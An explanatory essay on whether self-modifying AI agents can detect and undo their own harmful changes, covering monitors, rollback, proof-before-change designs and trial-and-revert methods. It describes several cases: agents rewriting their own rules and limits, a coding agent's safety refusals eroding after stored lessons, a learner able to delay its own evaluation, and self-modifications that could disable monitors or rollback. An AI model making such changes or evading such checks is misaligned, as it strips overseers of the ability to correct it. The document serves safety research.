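# Can an AI system detect and undo its own harmful changes?

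## What it means for a system to detect and undo its own changes

A self-modifying AI system is one that can make lasting changes to whatever determines its own behaviour. Researchers have built such systems for decades, but they became common in everyday software with the arrival of agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps by running code and reading and writing files. An agent can often access its own code and files too.

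Some of the changes make the system worse. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write new operating rules for themselves after a failure. A separate program replayed old cases under each rule to decide whether to keep it, and rejected 383 rules. Of these, 211 fixed the failure that prompted them but broke a case that had worked before. An agent that checked only the failure it was trying to fix would have kept all 211.

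A *self-modification* is a lasting change that a system makes to its own instructions, code, weights or goals. A *harmful modification* is one that makes the system worse by the standard its designers or users held before the change. *Rollback* means returning the system to a saved earlier state, called a *checkpoint*.

### What a system can change in itself

Written instructions are the easiest part of itself for an AI system to change. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent used through Slack, Discord and other chat services. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is the starting text for a file that describes the agent's character, which the agent reads each session. It includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." The file also contains some of the agent's limits, including a rule against leaking private information, so the agent can change those too. The template's only check on changes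 is an instruction to tell the user about them.

A *harness* is the prompts, tools and code around a language model that turn it into an agent. Its code controls things that instructions to the model can't change, such as where an incoming message goes. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites this code in OpenClaw. MOSS collects conversations that went badly, has a coding agent diagnose and patch the cause, and installs the new version once the user agrees. On four audit tasks, one round of rewriting raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61 out of 1. These tasks were also the failures MOSS was given to fix, so the increase measures the repair but not whether anything else got worse.

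*Weights* are the numbers inside a language model that training normally sets. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a limited number of test runs. The model changed its weights by writing short programs, without any training. In its best session, its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, given the same task and tools, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

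Goals are harder to locate, because a system can hold them in text, code or weights. A change of goals differs from other changes because it alters what the system counts as better. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short written statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes over small safe ones, and had each agent improve a program over 15 rounds. In the main experiments, the software restored the original statement before every round. In one variation, the agents could revise it. Most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

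A change to one of these targets can affect another. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent store written lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these lessons, and 54.4% with them in view. Text meant to improve its programming had affected its behavior as a change in values would, although its weights were the same and nobody had edited a rule about refusing.

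### When to check a change

A system can check a change before making it, in a trial copy, or after the change is live. MOSS does all three. First, a coding agent reviews the plan for the patch and then the code. Next, MOSS starts several throwaway copies of the new version, isolated from the live system, and each copy works through the tasks that had gone wrong. During the 90 seconds after the switch, a supervising program outside the agent runs four health checks every five seconds. If three rounds in a row are clean, the supervisor confirms the new version; otherwise, it restores the last version known to work.

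Checks at each moment miss different faults. Reading code does not expose faults that appear only when the parts run together, such as two processes racing to update the same record. A trial copy lacks the user's stored data and the live traffic, which is why Cai and colleagues treat rollback as mandatory even for a version that passed its trial. The live checks establish only that the new version is running and answers status requests, so a version that ran smoothly but gave worse advice would pass them. MOSS might still detect the bad advice later, in its periodic scan of conversations, but that scan leads to another patch rather than a return to the old version.

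Checking a change after it goes live is more realistic than checking it beforehand because the check covers real users and data, but by then any harm is already reaching them.

### Four steps before a point of no return

To undo a harmful change, a system has to notice the harm, trace it to the change that caused it, decide to revert, and restore the old state. It has to finish before reverting becomes impossible or no longer helps, for example because someone has deleted the only good checkpoint or the agent has already sent the money.

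A monitor can make two kinds of error: a *false alarm*, when it reports a fault that doesn't exist, and a *miss*, when it fails to report a real one. A system that reverted every change would avoid every miss, but it would never improve. Monitors also have a *detection delay*, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. Engineers often watch a residual, the gap between a system's measured behaviour and what a model of correct behaviour predicts. Because measurements are noisy, they have to decide how large the gap must be, and how long it must last, before the alarm is raised. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the statistics, gives an example in which the alarm comes 60 samples after the change, which is about two months at one sample a day or one second at 60 samples a second. Shortening that delay would have caused a false alarm at sample 112, long before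 the change. If a system keeps modifying itself, a slow alarm also gives it time to build new changes on top of the bad one.

Control engineers treat tracing a fault as a separate job from detecting it. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines *detection* as establishing that a fault is present and when, and *isolation* as establishing its kind and location. When a system modifies itself, the cause of a fault is often a change, and it may be several changes together. Tayebati and colleagues periodically retest the whole set of accepted rules because rules that passed individually can do damage in combination. Removing the newest rule might fix the symptom but discard the wrong rule.

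*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that systems often fail to decide against a harmful change even when they have evidence of the harm. In its experiments, language models repeatedly optimised small programs that must check permission before acting. A typical optimisation stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed version. This was safe until the experimenters introduced a way to withdraw permission without changing the version number. New tests exposed the fault, but in 22 of 48 runs, software that ranked programs by their old scores kept choosing the same unsafe program, although a correct one was in the archive each time.

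A different rule produced the same result. It keeps the current program in place whenever that program and all its proposed replacements fail the tests. Zhang and colleagues directly compared this rule with going back to the original program in 14 such cases. The rule restored safety in none of them, while going back restored it in all 14. The monitor worked in every case, but the system lacked an instruction for what to do when no program passed.

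A system that decides to undo a change must also be able to restore its earlier state. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether changes that agents made to their own harnesses could be reversed. Over 600 tasks, 197 changes that improved performance failed the recovery check, and a standard repair procedure fixed none of them. Restoring one file may also leave its influence in later memories or in rules that the agent derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing these memories and rules, or on what happens when the agent starts adapting again after a repair. Older engineering fields face a similar problem. NASA's software handbook acknowledges that engineers cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and that no design can ensure recovery is always possible.

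### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose each of the four steps works 95% of the time, and failure at one doesn't change the chance of failure at another. The chance that all four work is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the system makes 20 harmful changes, it undoes about 16 and leaves about 4 in place. The chance that it undoes all 20 is 0.81²⁰, or less than 2%.

| Success rate of each step | Share of harmful changes undone | Expected to remain out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are undone |
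|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 6.9 | 0.02% |
| 95% | 81% | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 99% | 96% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.08 | 92% |

Real steps are not independent. If each of the four steps works for 95% of harmful changes, the share undone ranges from 80%, when no two steps fail on the same change, to 95%, when all the steps fail on the same changes. Overlap between failures would by itself, if anything, raise the average share undone.

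Engineers would measure a figure like 95% on ordinary faults, with the monitor, the records and the restore program all working, but a self-modification can damage those parts. One bad edit to harness code could stop the logs that the monitor reads, scramble the history needed for tracing and break the script that restores the checkpoint. For that change, the success rate of each step may be close to zero. If the fifth of 20 harmful changes disables the monitor and nobody outside notices, that change and the 15 after it all stay.

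A common cause of both the harmful change and the failure to undo it can also be present in the system from the start. In its one session on its own weights, the 9-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues studied ran 18 tests and submitted its ruinous edit anyway. The 27-billion-parameter model withdrew an edit that failed its tests. A model too weak to write a good edit may also be too weak to act on a bad test result, in which case the systems most likely to need to reject an edit would be the worst at deciding to do so. This explanation is plausible, but one session is thin evidence for it.

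Designers can restore some independence by keeping parts of the detection and recovery machinery out of the system's reach. MOSS runs its supervisor outside the agent's container and keeps a separate record of the last good version. The agents that Tayebati and colleagues tested could not edit the evaluator, the replayed cases or the *gate*, the program that decides whether to keep a proposed change. These measures protect the machinery from the system's changes, but they don't help with harms that the machinery never measures. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that regressions on behaviour outside the stored cases are undetectable.

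### What "reliably" could mean

In its weakest sense, "the system reliably undoes its harmful changes" means that it undoes them at some average rate, such as the 81% above. That may be enough for a spelling assistant, but it gives little assurance when a single harmful change left in place could be disastrous, because at any fixed rate below 100%, harmful changes that aren't undone accumulate as the system keeps changing.

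A stronger reading requires the chance that even one change goes wrong over the system's lifetime to stay below, say, 5%. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for the decision to adopt a change. Its rule uses sample tasks to estimate how much a new version gains on tasks that used to fail and how much it shifts the tasks that used to succeed. The rule adopts the version only if the gain outweighs the possible loss by a margin that allows for sampling error. Each adoption carries a small probability of error, and these probabilities add up, so staying under 5% allows each change 0.25% over 20 changes, or 0.005% over 1,000. In the four-step chain, 0.25% per change would require each step to work about 99.94% of the time. The basic result assumes a fixed mix of tasks and a fixed measure of reward, and it protects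 average reward, so some users' tasks may still get worse.

In the strongest sense, a system that can detect and undo its own harmful changes guarantees that none will survive under stated assumptions. There is no success rate to measure in this case, and the guarantee applies only if the assumptions hold.

All of these readings need a fixed standard of harm, which must be the one that designers or users held before the change. Otherwise a system could pass any test by changing what counts as a pass. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a formal version of this point by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016), in which self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent judges possible futures by the goals it has before it modifies itself. The earlier standard may be a bad one, and the designers or users are free to revise it, but under this definition the system may not revise it for them.

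That standard also differs from a test score. When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values on a programming-contest problem, scores fell for the agents that began with bold values and rose for those that began with cautious ones. A designer who had reasons for asking for caution might still call the cautious agents' revision harmful, despite their higher scores.

People who want self-modifying systems to be safe disagree about which meaning of "reliably" to aim for and where to spend the effort. The *proof-first* view holds that no change should happen without a proof that it is safe or beneficial. Its model is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The *post-hoc evaluation* view holds that it is enough to try a change, measure the result and undo the change if it did harm. The success-story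 algorithm of the 1990s worked this way, and so do recent language-model systems, which *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes as replacing the proof with an empirical check. A third view would require proofs only for the monitor that watches the changing system and for the *fallback*, a simpler, trusted controller or earlier version that takes over when the current one fails.

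## The case for proving a change safe before making it

Chip designers already prove a design correct before shipping it, because they can't patch a chip's circuits afterward. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the method in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008). A person chooses the next intermediate step, a theorem-proving program writes its formal proof, and a simple verifier checks every line. The verifier applies the same mechanical rules throughout, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system able to do both the designing and the proving might rewrite itself many times and still keep its goals.

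### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) turned the proof-first rule into a complete mathematical design. The machine has a single lifetime, divided into time steps, and its usual goal is to maximize expected reward over the time that remains. It starts with one program that acts in the world, perhaps badly at first, and another, the *proof searcher*, that looks for a rewrite of the machine's software that it can prove useful.

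The proofs start from axioms that the designers write into the initial software. Some describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Others cover the rewards and costs of actions, whatever the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the initial contents of memory, including the software itself. The rest define *utility*, the measure of success the machine must maximise.

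The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which copy in an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of the memory. No instruction can add an invalid step. The programs also produce candidate rewrites, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprogs* (switch programs).

The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a *target theorem*. In simplified notation, where u is expected utility from time t onwards, the theorem is:

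u(run the switch program at t) > u(keep the present software at t)

Keeping the present software includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. A machine that proves the inequality has therefore shown that switching now is better than waiting. It doesn't need to calculate exactly how much reward it would collect in either case. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes a moment to install, it may be easy to prove that the left side is larger. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed rule, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine accepts any change it can prove won't make things worse.

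Once it has the theorem, the machine checks that time t has not passed, waits until t, and hands control to the switch program. The switch program may rewrite all of the software, including the part that acts, the axioms, the utility function, and the proof searcher that approved the switch. It may install a new utility function only after the machine has proved that the new one is better according to the old one.

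### Why the check comes before the switch

A check made after a change is hard to trust when the machine can rewrite every part of itself. If the machine skipped the proof, ran the switch program and then measured the result, the switch program might already have replaced the code that takes the measurement, the record of earlier rewards, the definition of utility, and the code that restores the old version. A bad rewrite could leave behind a checker that passes bad rewrites, so the machine can rely on its original checker only until the switch.

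The first proof therefore has to cover everything that follows. Schmidhuber considers the objection that a harmless first rewrite might be followed by a destructive one. He answers that the target theorem compares total future utility, which includes the effects of every later change that the first one makes possible. In some environments the machine could even prove that it should delete the proof searcher. For example, if it earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, running the searcher only takes time away from that action.

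Schmidhuber's second reason to prefer proof is that a full test takes too long. The true value of a new version is the reward it would collect over the rest of the machine's life, so measuring it completely would use up that life, and the machine could test only one version. Verifying a proof takes little time. Early results and trial copies can give useful estimates long before the end, but they leave out whatever the change does later or outside the trial. A proof can cover those effects if the axioms describe them.

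The argument about the rewritten checker applies only if a change can alter any part of the system. Even in the Gödel machine, the switch program can't rewrite the clock or the part of memory that receives inputs. A designer could also protect a monitor and a saved copy of the old software from changes, as MOSS does with its supervisor. The argument would then not apply to a check that the monitor made after a change. Yudkowsky would not rely on such protection for a very capable system. His chapter advises designers to assume that the AI has full access to its own source code, and that nobody will be able to monitor or rewrite it against its will. On that assumption, designers can depend only on checks made before the system is powerful enough to resist correction.

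### How small risks add up

Yudkowsky observes in the same chapter that people who never aged would still die eventually, because even a small yearly risk of an accident accumulates. To live for a million years, they would need to bring the yearly risk close to zero. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) apply similar reasoning to self-modification, where no change should add a significant, independent chance of catastrophe.

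Suppose each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 changes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting the risk per change to one in a million lowers this to 0.1%, but it rises to 63% again after a million changes.

With proofs, risk doesn't accumulate in this way. If the axioms are true and the verifier works, the thousandth theorem is as certain as the first. Most of the risk is that the axioms are wrong, and all the proofs share that risk. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong in some way that matters, the chance of disaster from that error is at most 1%, whether the system makes 1,000 changes or a million. This is why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider statistical tests, such as an average score on a set of problems, unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic. Their example is a change to code that affects how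 the system represents its goals. They suggest only that something like proof may suit particular kinds of change at some stages of development.

Only the harmful changes that nobody undoes accumulate, but the 63% figure counts every harmful change as permanent. If the system undoes 81% of its harmful changes, as in the earlier four-step example, the figure falls to 17%. This calculation assumes that every harmful change is reversible. The table shows what happens if one harmful change in ten is irreversible, either because it disables the rollback machinery or because it does permanent damage before the alarm.

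| Share of reversible harmful changes undone | Chance that harm remains after 1,000 changes, if all are reversible | The same chance, if one in ten is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 63% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 17% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 9.5% |

In the last column, better monitoring can't bring the risk below 9.5%, so the dispute is largely about what fraction of harmful changes is irreversible. That fraction may be tiny for a coding assistant with backups on another computer. Yudkowsky has in mind systems that could stop people from correcting them, and a large share of the serious failures of those systems would be irreversible.

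A tester can also avoid the 63% by making the tests stricter as the changes go on. If the test for change number n has at most a 3%/n² chance of letting through a harmful change, the total chance of an error stays below 5% however many changes are made, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is only about 1.64. By the thousandth change, the allowance is 3 in 100 million, and tests that strict may take more resources than anyone has. The accumulation argument therefore rules out a fixed standard of testing for a system that never stops changing, but not testing in general.

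### The Löbian obstacle

The case for proof depends on a system being able to keep proving its changes safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a difficulty in what looks like the easiest case, where an agent tries to install a successor that reasons exactly as it does. They called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain it with a simple agent that has two parts. One part suggests an action and gives a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action is at least as good as a default. The other part checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the proof fails. An action can include installing a new version of the agent with the same two parts and the same theory T.

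1. To approve the new version, the agent has to prove that the new version's actions will be at least as good as the default.
2. The agent doesn't know in advance what the new version will observe or do. It knows that the new version will either take the default or take an action that it has proved, in T, to be at least as good.
3. To get from "the new version will have a proof" to "the action will be good", the agent needs the principle that whatever T proves about actions is true.
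4. The agent itself reasons in T, so T would have to prove this principle about itself. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules that out in every useful case: if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S.

Suppose the designers add the principle to T anyway. Let S be the statement that some disastrous action is at least as good as the default. By Löb's theorem, T now proves S, and it also proves that every other action is at least as good as the default. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can't prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct unless it already proves the statement. Human designers avoid the problem because they can believe that T's theorems are true without proving this in T.

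Fallenstein and Soares also give an example without formal logic. An agent has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed, at any time. If the agent waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. The agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button. An agent without this trust can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle that blocks good rewrites therefore also prevents this mistake, and a solution has to allow good rewrites while still preventing endless delay.

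Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also applies to the Gödel machine. The machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same axioms, because that would mean proving its own consistency. It also has trouble proving that any switch is strictly better than carrying on. As far as it can prove, its present axioms might contain a contradiction, which would let it "prove" any action good and so might lead it, by luck, to the best one. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which people may reasonably assume but the machine can't prove. If Fallenstein and Soares are right, the first proof would cover all later changes, as Schmidhuber holds, but the machine may be unable to find it.

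Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle. The simplest uses a stack of theories with ordinary set theory at the bottom. Each higher theory adds the axiom that the theorems of the one below are true. An agent that starts seven levels above the bottom can approve a successor one level down, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom and has to stop. Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next one's theorems are true, though only for certain statements, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. An agent using that sequence could justify rewrites indefinitely, although Fallenstein and Soares still regard the general problem as open.

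Another way is to limit what the agent may rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the problem much easier if the new part of the system can only think and the old part still controls what the system does. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead replaces the usual rules about knowledge and belief with two systems of rules that avoid the contradiction the usual ones cause when an agent reasons about itself.

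Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid Löb's theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this point to Stuart Armstrong and sketch the first results on how agents that maximise expected utility could keep their properties over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* similarly finds it plausible that a system which weighs arguments and can change its mind could trust its own future estimates. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one early probabilistic system had the button problem in almost the same form. And if each approval is only probably right, the risk may again grow with every change, which was the reason for wanting proofs.

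The obstacle matters less for modest changes. An agent can prove that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one, and the proof needs no general claim about its successor's reasoning. People can also check a successor themselves, using a stronger theory than the agent has.

### What the axioms leave out

Schmidhuber doesn't consider Rice's theorem a problem for Gödel machines, though critics of proof often cite it. The theorem shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being safe. It concerns all programs and infinitely many inputs, while a Gödel machine has a finite life and needs proofs only for the changes it makes. If no proof exists for a change, the machine doesn't make it. Similarly, engineers can prove that a particular chip multiplies correctly, although no program could decide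 this for every design.

Requiring proof before every change protects safety but limits improvement. The system rejects every good change that it can't prove good, either because no proof exists or because it runs out of time to find one. An agent that improves by rewriting its own instructions, which are in English, could end up rejecting almost all of its good changes.

False axioms are more dangerous than missing proofs because they let bad changes through. A programmer could have proved the stored permission checks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments safe using the axiom that withdrawing permission always changes the token's version. Once the experimenters made that axiom false, every step of the proof would still have been valid, but the program would have let in people who no longer had permission. A system that relies on proofs therefore also needs a way to detect when its axioms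 stop being true.

In his chapter, Yudkowsky tells a story about a similar failure, which he warns may be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed a test on photographs they had held back. It then failed the army's own tests, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue against relying on testing, but it applies equally to axioms, since researchers who had described the world from those photographs could have made the same mistake in formal language.

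Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical machines make errors, so a realistic Gödel machine would have to prove that statements are true with some probability. Designers can make the probability of a hardware error very small, but each change would still carry some risk.

The definition of utility is the hardest axiom to get right. Yudkowsky considers an AI whose goals come from a network trained to recognise smiling human faces. During development, the AI can satisfy the network only by making people smile. Once it is powerful enough, it might do so by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. A rewrite could therefore be catastrophic even with a flawless proof that it would produce more of what the network recognises.

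Steve Omohundro, a proponent of formal guarantees for AI, replies to critics who point to such gaps that if a system really does guarantee a safety property, there is a formal proof of it, and that making the proof explicit is worthwhile where practical. Omohundro doesn't claim that formal methods can find the right rules for every safety property people might want. The argument is a good reason to write out the assumptions behind any promised guarantee, so that others can challenge them one by one, but it helps less with properties that nobody knows how to state. Bas Steunebrink and colleagues go further and argue against requiring proof for self-modification at all.

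### What machine-checked mathematics changes

Until recently, the most practical objection to proof was the amount of work it took. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that theorem provers could not prove an entire chip correct on their own, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with proof length. Schmidhuber answered the same objection by pointing to theorems whose proofs already relied heavily on computers, such as the four-colour theorem.

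AI systems have since removed much of that labour in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community certified it the next day after several independent checks. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a proof its models had found a month earlier, of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. The Lean version of that proof was ready the next day.

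For self-modifying systems, how people checked these results matters as much as the results. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a Lean proof, because a much simpler program rejects any invalid step. Fallenstein and Soares's agent works in a similar way, with an intelligent component that makes suggestions, which may be wrong, and a simple verifier that decides whether to accept them. It is now plausible to require a coding agent to supply a proof with each patch, for instance that a faster routine gives the same output as the old one, or that no path through the code sends a payment without the user's approval. A few years ago, such proofs would have been too expensive for most software.

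Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, which limits what a theory can prove about itself regardless of effort. It also doesn't supply the statement to prove. A verifier can confirm that a proof establishes a statement as written, but people have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. That is feasible when the statement takes a few lines and uses terms with exact definitions. For example, mathematicians agree on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859.

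There is no agreed formal statement of "This change does not make the agent less safe." The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied became much more willing to write harmful code after it stored some lessons about ordinary programming. To rule that out in advance, a prover would need a formal definition of harmful code and a way to derive, from billions of weights, how the model responds to any request when given those lessons. Faster theorem proving may help with the derivation, but no mathematical result so far shows that a manageable proof exists. The definition has to come from people, who disagree about borderline cases and meet new kinds of harm after they have written it. Proof before a change is therefore most useful for narrow, exact requirements, such as that a simple fallback can always take over, which requires no proof about the rest of the system's behaviour.

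## The case for trying changes and undoing the bad ones

Most changes that an AI system makes to itself have no exact requirement that they could be proved to meet. Suppose a coding agent gives itself a new tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the tool's value depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and that a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody can work out the tool's value from its code, but running the agent on 60 test tasks gives a fair estimate. Supporters of post-hoc evaluation would let the agent add the tool, compare its results before and after, and remove the tool if the results got worse. This limits the harm from a mistake to what happens before the tool is removed, and lets the agent keep improvements that it could never have proved.

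This view assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than predicting it, as Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX*. GoEX is a program that carries out actions proposed by language models, such as sending messages or editing a database. Its designers wanted people to supervise these actions without reading all the code, because people find it hard to tell from code what it will do but can often easily see what it did. They compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably a better check than reading the recipe.

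This approach works only if the system can undo the changes that the check rejects. GoEX can store versions of files in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, or hold a database transaction open until the user approves it. Both methods restore the old state exactly. Another method uses fewer resources and asks a language model to write a reverse action. GoEX can test that action in an isolated copy first, but it isn't guaranteed to restore the old state. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage in advance, for instance by letting the model read mail but not send it.

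GoEX handles actions in the outside world. Self-modifications are often easier to undo than those actions, because an agent's instructions and harness code are ordinary files, but they may be harder to judge. Patil and colleagues concede that for an audit report it might be better to check the process rather than the result. A wrong report can look just like a right one, and similarly, a self-modification can add a routine that passes every test but leaves a security hole.

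### The success-story algorithm

Six years before he published the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber co-wrote a paper on a method that needs no proofs. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that learns over a single run and receives occasional rewards. Its *policy*, typically a table of probabilities for choosing the next action, determines what it does. Some actions change the policy, so the learner can also change how it learns. The success-story algorithm determines which of these changes to keep.

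The algorithm stores what it needs on a *stack*, a list that a program can add to or remove from only at the top.

1. Before an action changes part of the policy, the program copies the old part onto the stack.
2. From time to time the program runs a check. At the first one, it puts a tag on the stack with the current time and the total reward so far.
3. At each later check, it calculates the reward per step since the newest tag and compares this with the reward per step since the tag below. If there is no tag below, it uses the average over the learner's whole life.
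4. If the newer figure is higher, the changes made since the newest tag stay for now, and the program adds another tag. Otherwise it puts the old policy parts back, removes the tag and repeats the comparison one level down.

Write R(t) for the total reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on for the times on the surviving tags. After every check, the following holds:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

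Each surviving change therefore marks the start of a rise in average reward that has lasted up to now.

Suppose the total reward is 50 at time 100, 120 at time 200 and 170 at time 300, with a check at each of these times. The learner changes its policy just after the first check and again just after the second. At time 300 the program has these figures:

| Period ending at time 300 | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
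|---|---|---|---|
| Since the second change | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Since the first change | 120 | 200 | 0.6 |
| Whole life | 170 | 300 | 0.57 |

The learner earned 0.5 per step before the first change, 0.7 between the two changes and 0.5 after the second. Its average since the second change (0.5) is less than its average since the first (0.6), so the program undoes the second change. It then keeps the first change because 0.6 is more than the overall average of 0.57. The rule amounts to checking whether each period was better than the one before it.

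The algorithm evaluates a change by everything that happens afterwards, including the effects of later changes. A change that helps only by making later improvements possible therefore gets credit for them, but a change can also get blamed for later mistakes. If the total at time 300 had been 140, the learner would have earned 0.2 per step since the second change, 0.45 since the first and 0.47 over its whole life. The algorithm would have undone both changes, although the first had raised the rate from 0.5 to 0.7. It can detect a decline, but it can isolate the cause only crudely, by removing the newest changes first.

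A complete test of a change would take the learner's whole lifetime, so the success-story algorithm treats the record so far as the only evidence available. Any later check can undo a change that an earlier check kept.

In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on a simulated agent in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the squares to its left and right were free. It searched for short programs that led from the start to a goal, and after each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions in the winning program. It had four goals at first, and the researchers added a harder one every ten rounds until there were seven. They ran the search with and without the algorithm, using the best learning rate for each.

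When the agent kept its policy from one set of goals to the next, it needed 1.82 million steps without undoing and 873,000 with it. At the end, 996 changes were in force without undoing, compared with 63 with it. Undoing helped because success at one goal could make the next harder to reach. After the agent found the fifth goal, its probabilities favoured the shortest solution so strongly that it searched for the sixth for a long time without reward. The algorithm then removed changes until its average reward recovered, which made the sixth goal easier to find. Undoing also made the agent less sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate.

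The maze suits this method well. The reward measured exactly what the designers wanted, and a bad change cost nothing except search time.

According to the paper, the algorithm may not find the best policy or increase reward steadily, and its designers can't say how fast a learner will improve. It also makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, because then no change can pass. An environment that is getting easier is more worrying for safety, because reward can rise after a harmful change, and the algorithm will then keep that change.

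No general rule for when to check works well, also because nobody knows how long a reward will take to arrive. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore let the policy influence the timing. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) presents this as a strength, since the learner can extend an evaluation until its statistics are reliable. But according to the 1997 paper, the learner can also use this control to avoid evaluation for a while. In an experiment on learning mathematical functions, each check came only after the learner had collected five more rewards, so a change that cut off all reward would have postponed its own check. The learner could still reach a check by chance, because the program kept every instruction's probability at 0.001 or higher.

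### Experience-based AI

Bas Steunebrink worked at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, gives his three objections to proof:

- Proofs rely on idealised assumptions, which describe the real world and the constraints people want to impose inaccurately and incompletely.
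- Because of Löb's theorem, a system that relies on proofs gradually loses trust in its future versions.
- Finding a worthwhile change that is provably beneficial takes either tremendous foresight or an impossibly large search.

The first objection is the problem of false axioms, and the second is the Löbian obstacle, which researchers have only partly overcome. The third is somewhat weaker than it was in 2016, because AI systems can now suggest changes easily and find long proofs, but it still applies to benefits that have no formal statement.

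*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) adds that the utility function behind such proofs may itself be flawed. Schmidhuber himself invented the Gödel machine. But a flawed measure of success would also mislead a system that tests its changes.

In the talk *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) proposes an alternative called *experience-based AI*, in which self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system stores what it knows in many small pieces and adds new pieces without overwriting old ones. It phases in a new piece slowly as experience supports it, and drops the piece if experience contradicts it. The system doesn't need to reason about a change beforehand, because the evidence comes from what the change has already done. Steunebrink calls this a backward-looking "proof".

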